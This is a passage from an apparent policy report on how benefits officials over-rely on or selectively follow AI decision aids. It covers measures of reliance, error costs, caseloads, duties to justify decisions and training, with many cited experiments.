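Very small samples are also a problem, because an official who rejects all four of the wrong recommendations she sees has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of opportunities. Her rate becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

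In the used-car experiment, accuracy improved, but participants showed no clear gain in their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. The other also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. The first group made the right decision 61.8% of the time, and the second 66.9%. But the second group accepted more advice, both correct and wrong. It accepted 77.4% of correct advice, compared with 67.8% in the first group, and rejected 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

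These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the simple display and 0.38 for the fuller one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues also conclude that the display did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often with the system, which was right more often than they were. If an office used a less accurate aid, the same display could reduce accuracy.

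A remedy can raise d′ only if it helps officials find or use evidence about the particular case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training among the obstacles to noticing such evidence. A general warning that the software makes mistakes doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so it can only move officials' threshold unless it prompts them to open the file.

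### Would the official have made the mistake anyway?

An official who accepts wrong advice may have reached the same wrong conclusion before she saw it. The over-reliance rate counts her mistake all the same, although the advice did not cause it. To separate the two, many researchers ask participants for an answer, show them the advice and then let them change their minds. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure. It allows two further measures:

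- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people correct after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, made by doctors in some studies and members of the public in others. People switched answers 34% of the time when the AI system correctly disagreed with their first answer, and 20% of the time when it wrongly disagreed. These figures imply a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. They also stuck to their own answers too often, whereas critics of automation worry that people defer too much.

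The best remedy therefore depends on how accurate the people and the aid are. In one of the datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI system was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people would have done much better by simply accepting more advice. In another dataset, people judging the tone of book reviews were right 88% of the time and the system 84%. Accepting more or less advice would not have helped them much, and they needed to get better at choosing when to accept it.

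A public body can use the same procedure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them reconsider. However, asking for a first answer changes the task. Officials who normally see a flag before they open the file would have to form an opinion without it, which might itself reduce automation bias.

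Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to this definition. An official cannot know in advance which advice is wrong. If a recommendation has an 80% chance of being correct and nothing in the file counts against it, she should accept it. One in five such acceptances will still count as over-reliance, so no office should expect to reduce its over-reliance rate to zero.

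The researchers instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI system's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A second ideal decision-maker must accept the system's answer as often as people did, but chooses the best cases in which to do so. Suppose the first would get 90 decisions in 100 right, the second 88, and people 80. Of the ten extra decisions people get wrong, two are due to accepting the system's answer too often or too rarely, and eight to accepting it in the wrong cases.

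Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants accept too much advice. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so making participants more sceptical would have addressed the smaller problem. Because the ideal is difficult to estimate when every case is unique, they repeated the calculation with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusion.

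### Measuring the gap between groups

A remedy can make officials defer less to the aid without closing the adherence gap, as in the earlier example of a general warning. Suppose that before a remedy, officials follow adverse recommendations in 90% of cases for group X and 80% for group Y, and that afterwards they do so in 75% and 65%. The gap is 10 percentage points both times.

The result looks different if the office counts overrides. Before the remedy, officials overrode adverse advice twice as often for group Y as for the other group (20% against 10%). Afterwards they did so 1.4 times as often (35% against 25%), although the gap was still 10 percentage points. A manager could therefore report either no change or a large improvement from the same decisions. The gap in percentage points seems the better main measure because it shows how many people the difference affects, but the office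 should choose its measure before it sees the results.

A gap can also appear when officials treat everyone alike. Suppose they accept 95% of correct adverse advice and 70% of wrong adverse advice, whoever the claimant is. If the advice is wrong in 10% of cases for group X and 40% for group Y, they will follow it 92.5% of the time for X and 85% for Y. This 7.5-point gap arises only because the aid makes more mistakes about group Y. The office therefore has to calculate the gap separately for correct and wrong advice.

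Signal detection can then help to explain any remaining gap. Officials may demand stronger evidence before they reject a flag on one group, which would appear as a higher c and suggest a bias in how they weigh the evidence. Or they may find wrong flags harder to recognise for one group, perhaps because they are unfamiliar with foreign payslips. This would appear as a lower d′, and if unfamiliarity is the cause, officials need better information about the documents.

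### When one mistake is worse than another

Final accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, which few people would accept in a benefits office. If all 1,000 recommendations in the worked example were for stopping a payment, accepting a wrong one would leave a claimant without money she was owed, while rejecting a correct one would let an overpayment continue. The table gives the total harm from mistakes, counting each missed overpayment as one unit.

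| | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments wrongly stopped | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| Overpayments missed | 40 | 120 | 56 |
| Total cost if both are equally bad | 180 | 220 | 156 |
| Total cost if a wrong stop is three times as bad | 460 | 420 | 356 |

Fix A now looks better than doing nothing. It prevents 40 wrongful stops but adds 80 missed overpayments, so it is worth having if a wrongful stop is more than twice as bad as a missed overpayment. People who disagree about Fix A may therefore agree on the facts and differ only on how much harm a wrongful stop does. Fix B is better than Fix A however the two errors are weighted, because it has the same number of wrongful stops and fewer missed overpayments.

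How readily an official should reject a recommendation also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If W is the harm from a wrongful stop and M the harm from a missed overpayment, she should reject a recommendation to stop a payment whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds M ÷ (M + W). This threshold is 50% when the two harms are equal and about 17% when a wrongful stop is five times as bad. In the example, 20% of the recommendations are wrong, so at the 17% threshold an official who knew nothing else about a claim should refuse to stop the payment. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) expresses the same idea in signal detection terms, where the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the ratio of costs to benefits.

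People tend to move their decision threshold in the right direction but not far enough. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes this pattern, which psychologists call "sluggish beta", in studies of quality control, dental X-rays and military target detection. An office that tells its staff how serious a wrongful stop is should therefore check whether they have changed their decisions enough.

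The consequences are reversed when the aid recommends continuing a payment. An official who wrongly accepts that advice misses an overpayment, and one who wrongly rejects it stops a payment that was due. An office should report its error rates separately for adverse and favourable advice. Otherwise, a remedy could reduce missed overpayments but stop more payments that were due, without changing the overall error rates.

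Administrative costs are easier to count than harm to claimants, and they can dominate an evaluation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI flags to find payment errors in the main US food-benefit programme. It assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, and it compares the options by the cost of review and how many jurisdictions reach a target. Neither measure includes the effect on a household when a reviewer accepts one of the 20% of flags that are wrong.

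### When nobody knows the right answer

Every measure so far, except the override rate and the overall adherence gap, requires knowing which advice was correct. This is simplest when the question is factual, such as whether a claimant declared her earnings, and the office can check the records. It is harder when an official has to judge whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment, because competent officials may disagree. For some decisions the office can wait for the outcome, but it may see outcomes only for people who received a particular decision.

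One solution is to ask a panel of experts. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts judged each price without seeing the AI system's advice or the sales website's own rating. Hiding the advice is important. If supervisors in a benefits office saw the flag before judging the file, they might defer to it too, and the office would then record officials' mistakes as correct decisions.

Even an independent panel makes mistakes, and random mistakes make officials seem more over-reliant than they are and an effective remedy seem weaker than it is. Suppose the panel misclassifies a random 10% of the recommendations in the worked example. The over-reliance rate before any remedy would appear to be 78% instead of 70%, because some of the accepted advice that the panel marked wrong was in fact correct. Fix B, which actually cuts the rate by 20 points, would appear to cut it by about 14.

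Another solution is to use seeded cases, which are test cases with a known right answer placed among ordinary ones. The answer key is reliable, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can make reviewers seem to detect more mistakes than they really do.

More expertise may not settle whether a decision is fair. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well people detect unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness. Where experts continue to disagree about a case, an office can still measure whether officials opened the relevant documents and whether they treat similar claims alike. Those measures show whether officials decide carefully and consistently, but not whether their decisions are right.

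### Counting time and delay

A remedy that makes officials check more carefully usually takes time. If Fix B adds six minutes to each of the 1,000 decisions, the office spends 100 extra hours to get 24 more decisions right, or a little over four hours for each. That could be worthwhile if it keeps a family from losing its income. But if a decision used to take 20 minutes and the office hires nobody, its staff will complete 23% fewer decisions a day, and claimants will wait longer, including those whose flags were never in doubt.

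Speed also has drawbacks, often for someone else. *Counting the Bandages* illustrates this with simulated reviews of briefs for a client. Reviewers who were led to expect far too few errors saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. But a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, and correcting each of those was assumed to take 600 minutes, an average loss of 135 minutes across all briefs. Although the simulation does not show how officials would behave, it shows why an office that records only the minutes its reviewers save could mistake a loss for a gain. In a benefits office, the later losses would include appeals, repayments and the claimant's own time.

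The results can also change as officials get used to the aid. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model decision-makers who respond differently depending on how often they see advice, how often it is adverse and how many mistakes they notice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of such changes. The over-reliance rate six months after a remedy may be quite different from the rate in the first week, so an office needs to measure it more than once.

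## Do more time and a duty to justify decisions help?

A lighter caseload gives an official time to check a flag, and a duty to justify her decision gives her a reason to check it. She may well need both, because she may still trust the flag when she has time to check it, and she may be too busy to open the file even when she has to justify her decision.

### How a heavy workload could distort decisions

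If officials follow flags partly because checking takes effort, a heavy caseload should make automation bias worse. An official who has 15 minutes for a claim can't easily spend ten of them tracing a payslip. A lighter caseload gives her more time, but it reduces errors only if she spends that time on the evidence.

Workload could also affect how officials treat different groups. Andersen and Guul (2019), in *Reducing Minority Discrimination at the Front Line*, discuss two ways this might happen. An official who is already stretched may avoid people from a group she believes needs more of her time. Or a stereotype may influence her without her noticing. People can often set a stereotype aside, but this takes attention, and busy people have less of it. In one study, emergency doctors showed more implicit racial bias (bias that people don't consciously endorse) after extremely busy shifts than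 before them. That study couldn't assign busy shifts at random, so something else about those shifts may explain the result.

### Do people in a hurry accept more wrong advice?

Studies have found automation bias among radiologists who examined one scan at a time with a computer's help, although researchers have usually thought that it arises only when people juggle several tasks at once. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often participants acted on incorrect alerts or missed errors that the system had not flagged.

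One possible explanation is that how hard advice is to verify matters more than how many other tasks a person has. If so, five extra minutes per claim would help an official who can open the claimant's payslips with one click, but not one who has to request them from another office.

Some experiments have found that time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and others that it makes them rely less. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was real and made substantial errors on about half of the images.

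The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one type of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), a participant whose unaided estimate was correct changed it to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 19 of the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it. These results are also compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, so they don't prove that time pressure had no effect.

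When participants made this kind of error under time pressure, their estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points from the true figure, compared with 19.4 points without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test this difference statistically. Each group had only 19 such errors, and their sizes varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

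There is better evidence that participants moved closer to the advice when a countdown limited their time. The researchers measured this on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Someone who first estimated 20%, saw advice of 40% and then answered 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

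However, nobody repeated the task without the AI system. People who estimate the same image twice will often give two different answers, and some of those answers will move toward the advice by chance. The scale counts these changes as reliance, and the 7% may include some of them too. If people's answers vary more when they hurry, that alone could account for part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

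The 7% also isn't an over-reliance rate, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was correct. If the advice had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of them, for example, the 38 errors would give an over-reliance rate of 27%.

The AI system's advice turned 38 correct assessments into wrong ones and 29 wrong ones into correct ones. Yet participants' estimates were closer to the true figure on average when they had the system's help. The average error was 11.7 points with help and 13.6 without it when participants had enough time, and 12.2 with help and 15.3 without it when they had ten seconds. The aid may therefore be most useful to people in a hurry, who also seem to rely on it most, although the extra benefit under time pressure was not statistically significant.

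Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a heavy caseload. The pathologists also had all the evidence in front of them, whereas benefits officials have to open documents to find it. Time pressure could do more harm in benefits work if it stops officials from opening those documents.

### What happened when Danish teachers had more time?

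The most direct evidence that workload affects discrimination comes from four experiments that Andersen and Guul ran with Danish schoolteachers. None of the experiments involved an algorithm, so they are relevant to selective adherence only if the same stereotypes influence how officials use advice.

In autumn 2012, 890 teachers at 230 schools read about a pupil with social and emotional difficulties. Some read that his name was Mathias and others that it was Yousef. They rated from 1 to 5 how wise it would be to take him into their own class, and the ratings were 0.24 points lower for Yousef.

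In the same survey, teachers also read about a pupil with ADHD, called Anders or Ahmed, and said whether schools should generally move more pupils like him out of special education. The name made almost no difference (0.02 points). Andersen and Guul infer that teachers discriminated only when the pupil would add to their own work. This is plausible, but the earlier question was about a particular boy rather than a general policy, and the boys had different diagnoses. Support for the policy was also low whichever name was used (2.3 on average, compared with 3.2 for taking the boy into class), which left less room for a minority name to reduce it.

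In the third experiment, 258 teachers considered taking a pupil called Ahmed. Those who read that a second teacher would join the class for eight hours a week were about 0.4 points more willing to accept him, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Because every teacher read about Ahmed, the experiment shows that teachers respond to extra help, but not that extra help reduces discrimination.

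The fourth experiment, in spring 2014, actually changed teachers' working conditions. The researchers randomly gave some classes the resources for two additional lessons in reading and writing, including paid preparation time. The curriculum stayed the same, so teachers had more time to cover it. Near the end of this period, the teachers rated how wise it would be to accept a new pupil, called either Mathias or Yousef, who had concentration problems and a difficult home life. The table shows the average ratings from the 161 teachers who answered, calculated from the published estimates.

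| | Mathias | Yousef | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | 3.48 | 2.63 | −0.85 |
| Additional lessons | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

The additional lessons reduced the difference by 0.71 points, a statistically significant but imprecise result (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.3). The new pupil was hypothetical and the extra resources were about to end, so teachers could not have expected to use them to teach him. Andersen and Guul therefore think less pressure made the teachers less prone to unconscious bias.

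Teachers became more willing to take Yousef, whose average rating rose by 0.44 points, while Mathias's fell by 0.27. The fall could be due to chance, but if it was real, more than a third of the reduction in the gap came from treating the Danish boy worse. An office that measured only the gap would miss this.

Missing answers are another concern. Only 67% of the teachers with usual resources who read about Yousef answered the question, compared with 84% to 90% in the other groups. If the teachers in that group who didn't answer had given Yousef an average of 3.0, the estimated reduction would have fallen to about 0.59 points, close to the threshold for statistical significance. The reduction would have disappeared only if their average had been about 4.8 out of 5, which seems unlikely.

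Besides extra time, some teachers received regular reading tests for weak pupils, and others a language comprehension course as well. Andersen and Guul combined all three versions of the intervention in their analysis and did not measure whether the teachers felt less busy.

A larger field experiment in Sweden gives less reason for optimism. In January 2020, about 3,400 school principals received an email from an invented parent with either a Swedish or an Arabic name. The name made no clear difference to whether someone replied, but replies to Arabic names were about 15% less friendly on the researcher's index. Principals responsible for more pupils did not discriminate more. Principals who said they had enough time for emails showed slightly less discrimination in whether they replied, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

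The Swedish study measured real behaviour but could not assign caseloads at random, while the Danish study assigned resources at random but measured answers to an invented case. Neither shows what would happen if a benefits office gave its reviewers fewer claims. The Danish result is a good reason to test this, but Andersen and Guul warn that any benefit might fade once staff get used to their new conditions.

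### The time that a business case leaves out

Many public bodies buy decision aids to save time, which conflicts with giving officials more time to check the advice. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a month and spends 30 minutes on each. A new aid cuts this to 20 minutes, so the office expects to save 167 hours a month. But that estimate leaves out the 12 minutes per claim needed to check the aid's advice against the file. Checking every claim would take 200 hours, 33 more than the aid saves. If officials check only the 400 claims that the aid flags, the office still saves 87 hours, but nobody looks for errors in the other 600.

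The office might also cut staff as soon as it introduces the aid, leaving the remaining officials no time for the checks, even if its business case depends on them catching the aid's mistakes. Bruno Bossola, the technology chief of a software security company, argues that any business case that includes the time AI saves must also include the time needed for verification. He also warns against removing experienced staff before managers know how much checking the system needs. He cites a 2025 Local Government Association survey in which 52% of responding councils named staff capacity as a barrier to adopting AI, although only a third of councils took part.

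Bossola proposes an exercise to measure how long checking takes. Managers give an AI-written summary with a plausible omission to whoever covers for the usual reviewer, and time that person's investigation using the records normally available. If the team can't check all of the system's output at that speed, Bossola would narrow the system's role until the team can.

Asking staff whether the aid makes their work easier would not be enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

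### Why a duty to justify might help

Extra time would do little for an official who sees no reason to doubt the flag. Pre-decisional accountability is meant to give her a reason. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that people who expect to justify a decision to someone whose opinion they don't know can't simply say what that person wants to hear, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before anyone else can find them. Wilkins, in a 2019 master's thesis, credits Tetlock's research with showing that accountability can reduce certain biases and encourage more complex thought.

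On this account, the effect of a duty to justify decisions depends on when the official learns of it and whether she knows her audience's views. An official who learns of the duty only after she has decided is likely to defend what she did. If she knows of it beforehand but also knows what her supervisor thinks, she can adopt the supervisor's opinion without examining the case. Where managers have promoted a new model, following the model is the obvious way to satisfy them.

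Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise a similar concern about company managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but anticipating someone else's preferences sometimes leads to worse decisions. An official who had to defend her decision to an independent tribunal might therefore check the file more carefully than one who answered to the manager responsible for the model. An office could test this theoretical prediction by varying who reads the justifications.

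### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

The bias can be strong even when people know that an aid is unreliable. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

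These students underestimated the aid, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Making them more sceptical about its general accuracy would have made their beliefs less accurate, and they needed a reason to look at the other instruments.

Accountability can supply that reason, at least in some experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. If this result applies to benefits offices, managers need to choose carefully what they hold staff accountable for. Requiring an official to explain only how many claims she cleared encourages her to skip the check.

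The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in airline-type flight scenarios where they could make automation-related errors. Pilots whom the researchers made accountable did not perform significantly better. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among students and commercial pilots.

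Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other, so the link between the two does not show that accountability works if people feel it. The assigned duty may have added little, because pilots already know that they are responsible for a safe flight. Benefits officials whose decisions regularly go to appeal could be in a similar position, so another duty to justify decisions might change less for them than it did for students.

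Two smaller studies don't settle the question. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability may have made students with the less reliable aid reject more of its mistakes, but the difference would also disappear if students with the better aid rejected more correct advice. The result therefore doesn't show that accountability improved accuracy overall.

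*Check the box!* examined how thoroughly people check an AI system that helps to select staff. The researchers told 32 participants that they were responsible for the decision and gave 28 others no such message. At the level of information where participants spent most of their time, the responsible group made slightly more clicks (32 against 28) but spent less time (207 seconds against 234). Individuals varied so much that chance could easily explain both differences. A short reminder of responsibility is weaker than having to explain the decision to someone, so these results are little guide to the effect of a real duty to justify.

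Andersen and Guul's third experiment tested another form of accountability by telling some teachers that if Ahmed joined their class, the principal would monitor their test results closely and give feedback on any changes. These teachers were slightly less willing to accept him, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teachers could easily protect their class's results by refusing a pupil who might lower them. A benefits official whose manager tracks only missed overpayments has a similar incentive to follow every adverse flag.

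### Would it reduce selective adherence?

A duty to justify decisions might make an official notice that she is treating two similar claims differently. But she may also write a plausible reason for each decision, so a supervisor would have to compare justifications for similar claims from different groups to detect the unequal treatment.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to repeat their earlier experiment on selective adherence with Dutch participants, this time randomly assigning some of them to pre-decisional accountability. The conference abstract describes this design but gives no results.

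Such a test would need a very large sample. Even if accountability eliminated the 3.7-point adherence gap from the earlier citizen experiment, researchers would need roughly 8,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect a halving of the gap, they would need about 34,000. The earlier analysis included 792 citizens, so a null result from a similar sample would provide almost no evidence about whether accountability works.

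### Who should give reasons, and for which decisions?

An office that wants officials to justify their decisions has to choose which decisions the duty covers. Requiring reasons only when an official overrides the aid makes accepting its advice the easier choice. An official who is unsure about a flag can accept it with one click but would have to spend several minutes writing to override it. This rule may still seem natural, because overrides are less common and look like exceptions.

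The rule also affects what managers learn, because they receive a written explanation whenever an official disagrees with the aid, even when she is right, but nothing when she accepts one of its mistakes. If they use these explanations to look for poor decisions, they will find only unjustified overrides. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was especially pronounced where the screen encouraged people to accept advice without having to justify or verify it.

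The one-sided rule may make sense when an aid is much more accurate than the staff who use it. If most overrides reject correct advice, discouraging them will improve decisions overall, but the rule also discourages justified overrides.

Officials may still override an aid when doing so takes extra effort, as the Allegheny hotline workers did even though they needed a supervisor's approval. It isn't clear how many more flags they would have overridden if accepting them had needed approval too.

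An office could instead require reasons for every decision, for a random sample, or for adverse decisions only. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 600 to stop a payment and 400 to continue one. Officials override a tenth of each kind, and each written justification takes six minutes. The table compares the four rules, assuming for simplicity that the rules don't change any decisions.

| Reasons required for | Justifications | Staff time | Less writing if the advice is to stop the payment | Less writing if the advice is to continue it |
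|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 100 | 10 hours | Accept | Accept |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 100 hours | No difference | No difference |
| A random tenth of decisions | 100 | 10 hours | No difference | No difference |
| Adverse decisions only | 580 | 58 hours | Override | Accept |

Requiring officials to give reasons only when they override a recommendation gives them an incentive to accept it. Requiring reasons for every decision removes that incentive but takes ten times as long as requiring them only for overrides, and officials who have to write so many justifications may start copying the same sentence into each file. Requiring reasons for a random sample of decisions favours neither choice and takes no more time than requiring them only for overrides.

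Requiring officials to justify a sample of their decisions works only if they know about the sample in advance but can't tell which cases it will include. If they knew before deciding that a case was in the sample, they could check that file carefully and rush through the rest. If they find out only afterwards, they may have to reconstruct their reasons from memory, and some will invent better ones than they had. Briefly noting the documents they consulted as they make each decision would reduce this problem but take up some of the time that sampling saves.

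Requiring reasons only for adverse decisions gives claimants an explanation when they lose money. It also makes an official less likely to stop a payment just because the aid recommends it. But it gives her an incentive to override correct recommendations to stop a payment and to accept wrong recommendations to continue one. An office that considers a wrongful stop much worse than a missed overpayment might accept this, while one that considers them equally harmful should prefer a rule that doesn't favour either outcome.

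Whichever rule an office chooses, the content of the reasons matters as much as their number. If "the model flagged this claim" is an acceptable reason, an official can justify accepting the advice with almost no effort and without opening the file. The office could instead ask her to state on the form which document supports the decision and whether any document counts against it. Managers should also judge the official by what she could have known. An official who checked the file and reasonably accepted advice that later proved wrong has done her job, and blaming her for the outcome would encourage colleagues to override good advice to protect themselves.

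The office would have to allow time for writing justifications when it plans workloads. If officials had 20 minutes per claim and had to spend six of them on a justification, they would have only 14 left to read the evidence and decide.

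## Does training help?

Officials who have time to check and a reason to do so may still not know what to look for, and training could teach them. Some laws already require organisations to train staff who use AI. But a benefits office could mean several different things by "training". A trainer could:

- warn officials that the model makes mistakes and that people tend to follow it anyway
- teach them how the model errs, for instance that it often mistakes a backdated payment for extra earnings
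- give them practice claims on which the model is wrong, and show them afterwards what they missed
- teach them to avoid errors of judgement in general, such as looking only for evidence that supports a first impression

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But training may still reduce the bias, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

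### Is a warning enough?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample had dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong. All ten had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so a student who looked carefully could see the mistake. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

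The three groups made similar numbers of errors on the first five samples with wrong advice. On the next five, the students given no information made more errors than before, while the other two groups made about the same number. On those five, the students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the students given no information (p = .022).

Vicente and Matute conclude that an office should emphasise the risk of error rather than the system's accuracy. Their first experiment gives little support for this, because it found no significant difference between students who read "80% correct" and students who read "20% wrong" (p = .997). The "80% correct" group also did not differ significantly from the uninformed group, but that comparison does not show which wording works better.

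The uninformed students also estimated the system's error rate fairly accurately afterwards, at 22%. This was closer to the true 17% than the estimates of the "20% wrong" group (27%) and the "80% correct" group (35%). They had still followed its wrong advice more often. As in Skitka's flight simulation, a better estimate of the system's accuracy would probably not have helped.

In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI made people less likely to repeat the system's mistakes after the researchers switched the system off. This matters to an office whose staff use such a system for only some claims, because they could carry its mistakes over to the rest. In the third experiment, the warning again gave some protection, but people with the system's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

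The main measure in these experiments covers only the samples the system got wrong, so it can't show whether a warning also leads people to reject correct advice.

### Does AI literacy make people more discerning?

Lessons in AI literacy explain how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) measured the effect of such a lesson on both kinds of error. They randomly gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and tips for using it. The pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

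| | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right choice about whether to accept | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The pupils who read the longer text accepted somewhat less wrong advice, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. These pupils also rejected nearly twice as much correct advice, a statistically significant difference. d′, which measures how well pupils told good advice from bad, fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. The sample is too small to show that the text made them worse at this, but there is no sign that it made them better.

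Such blanket distrust would do more harm in an office with a more accurate aid. In the earlier example with 800 correct and 200 wrong recommendations, the same changes would lead officials to reject 14 more wrong recommendations and 142 more correct ones.

Pupils spent an average of only 4.3 minutes on the lesson's text. Afterwards they felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but hardly better informed about its limitations. Knowing that a language model predicts the next word also seems unlikely to help anyone find the faulty step in a maths puzzle. The researchers excluded five pupils who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds, so the remaining groups may have differed in how careful they were.

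Two earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru report that Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In 2021, Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text explaining that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. People could learn from that text when to be suspicious, which may explain why it worked. For example, a benefits official who learns that the model does badly on claims from self-employed people has a reason to check those claims first, but no new reason to doubt the rest.

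Practice may also help more than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

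Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted complete prompts almost as often as the other group (74.4% against 79.2%). When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

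The evidence that the workshop taught selective caution, which an office would want, is weaker than the percentages make it look. The workshop's effect on whether pupils accepted prompts did not differ significantly between incomplete and complete prompts (p = .228). The school's timetable, rather than chance, determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop then missed the test. The study also measured whether pupils accepted poor prompts, which is a different mistake from accepting wrong advice.

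The workshop used exercises from other subjects, so its lessons seem to have transferred to new material. But the pupils' ratings of their understanding of AI did not reliably predict how they behaved. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI-literacy questionnaire, but their scores on recognising AI persuasion did not differ significantly from the control group's. An office that judges a course by a questionnaire at the end could conclude that the course worked even if officials still accept as many wrong flags as before.

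### Does it help to see the aid fail?

Officials who have only heard that an automated aid makes mistakes may not believe they will encounter one. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants experienced the aid's rare failures during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the available information each participant looked at before acting on a recommendation.

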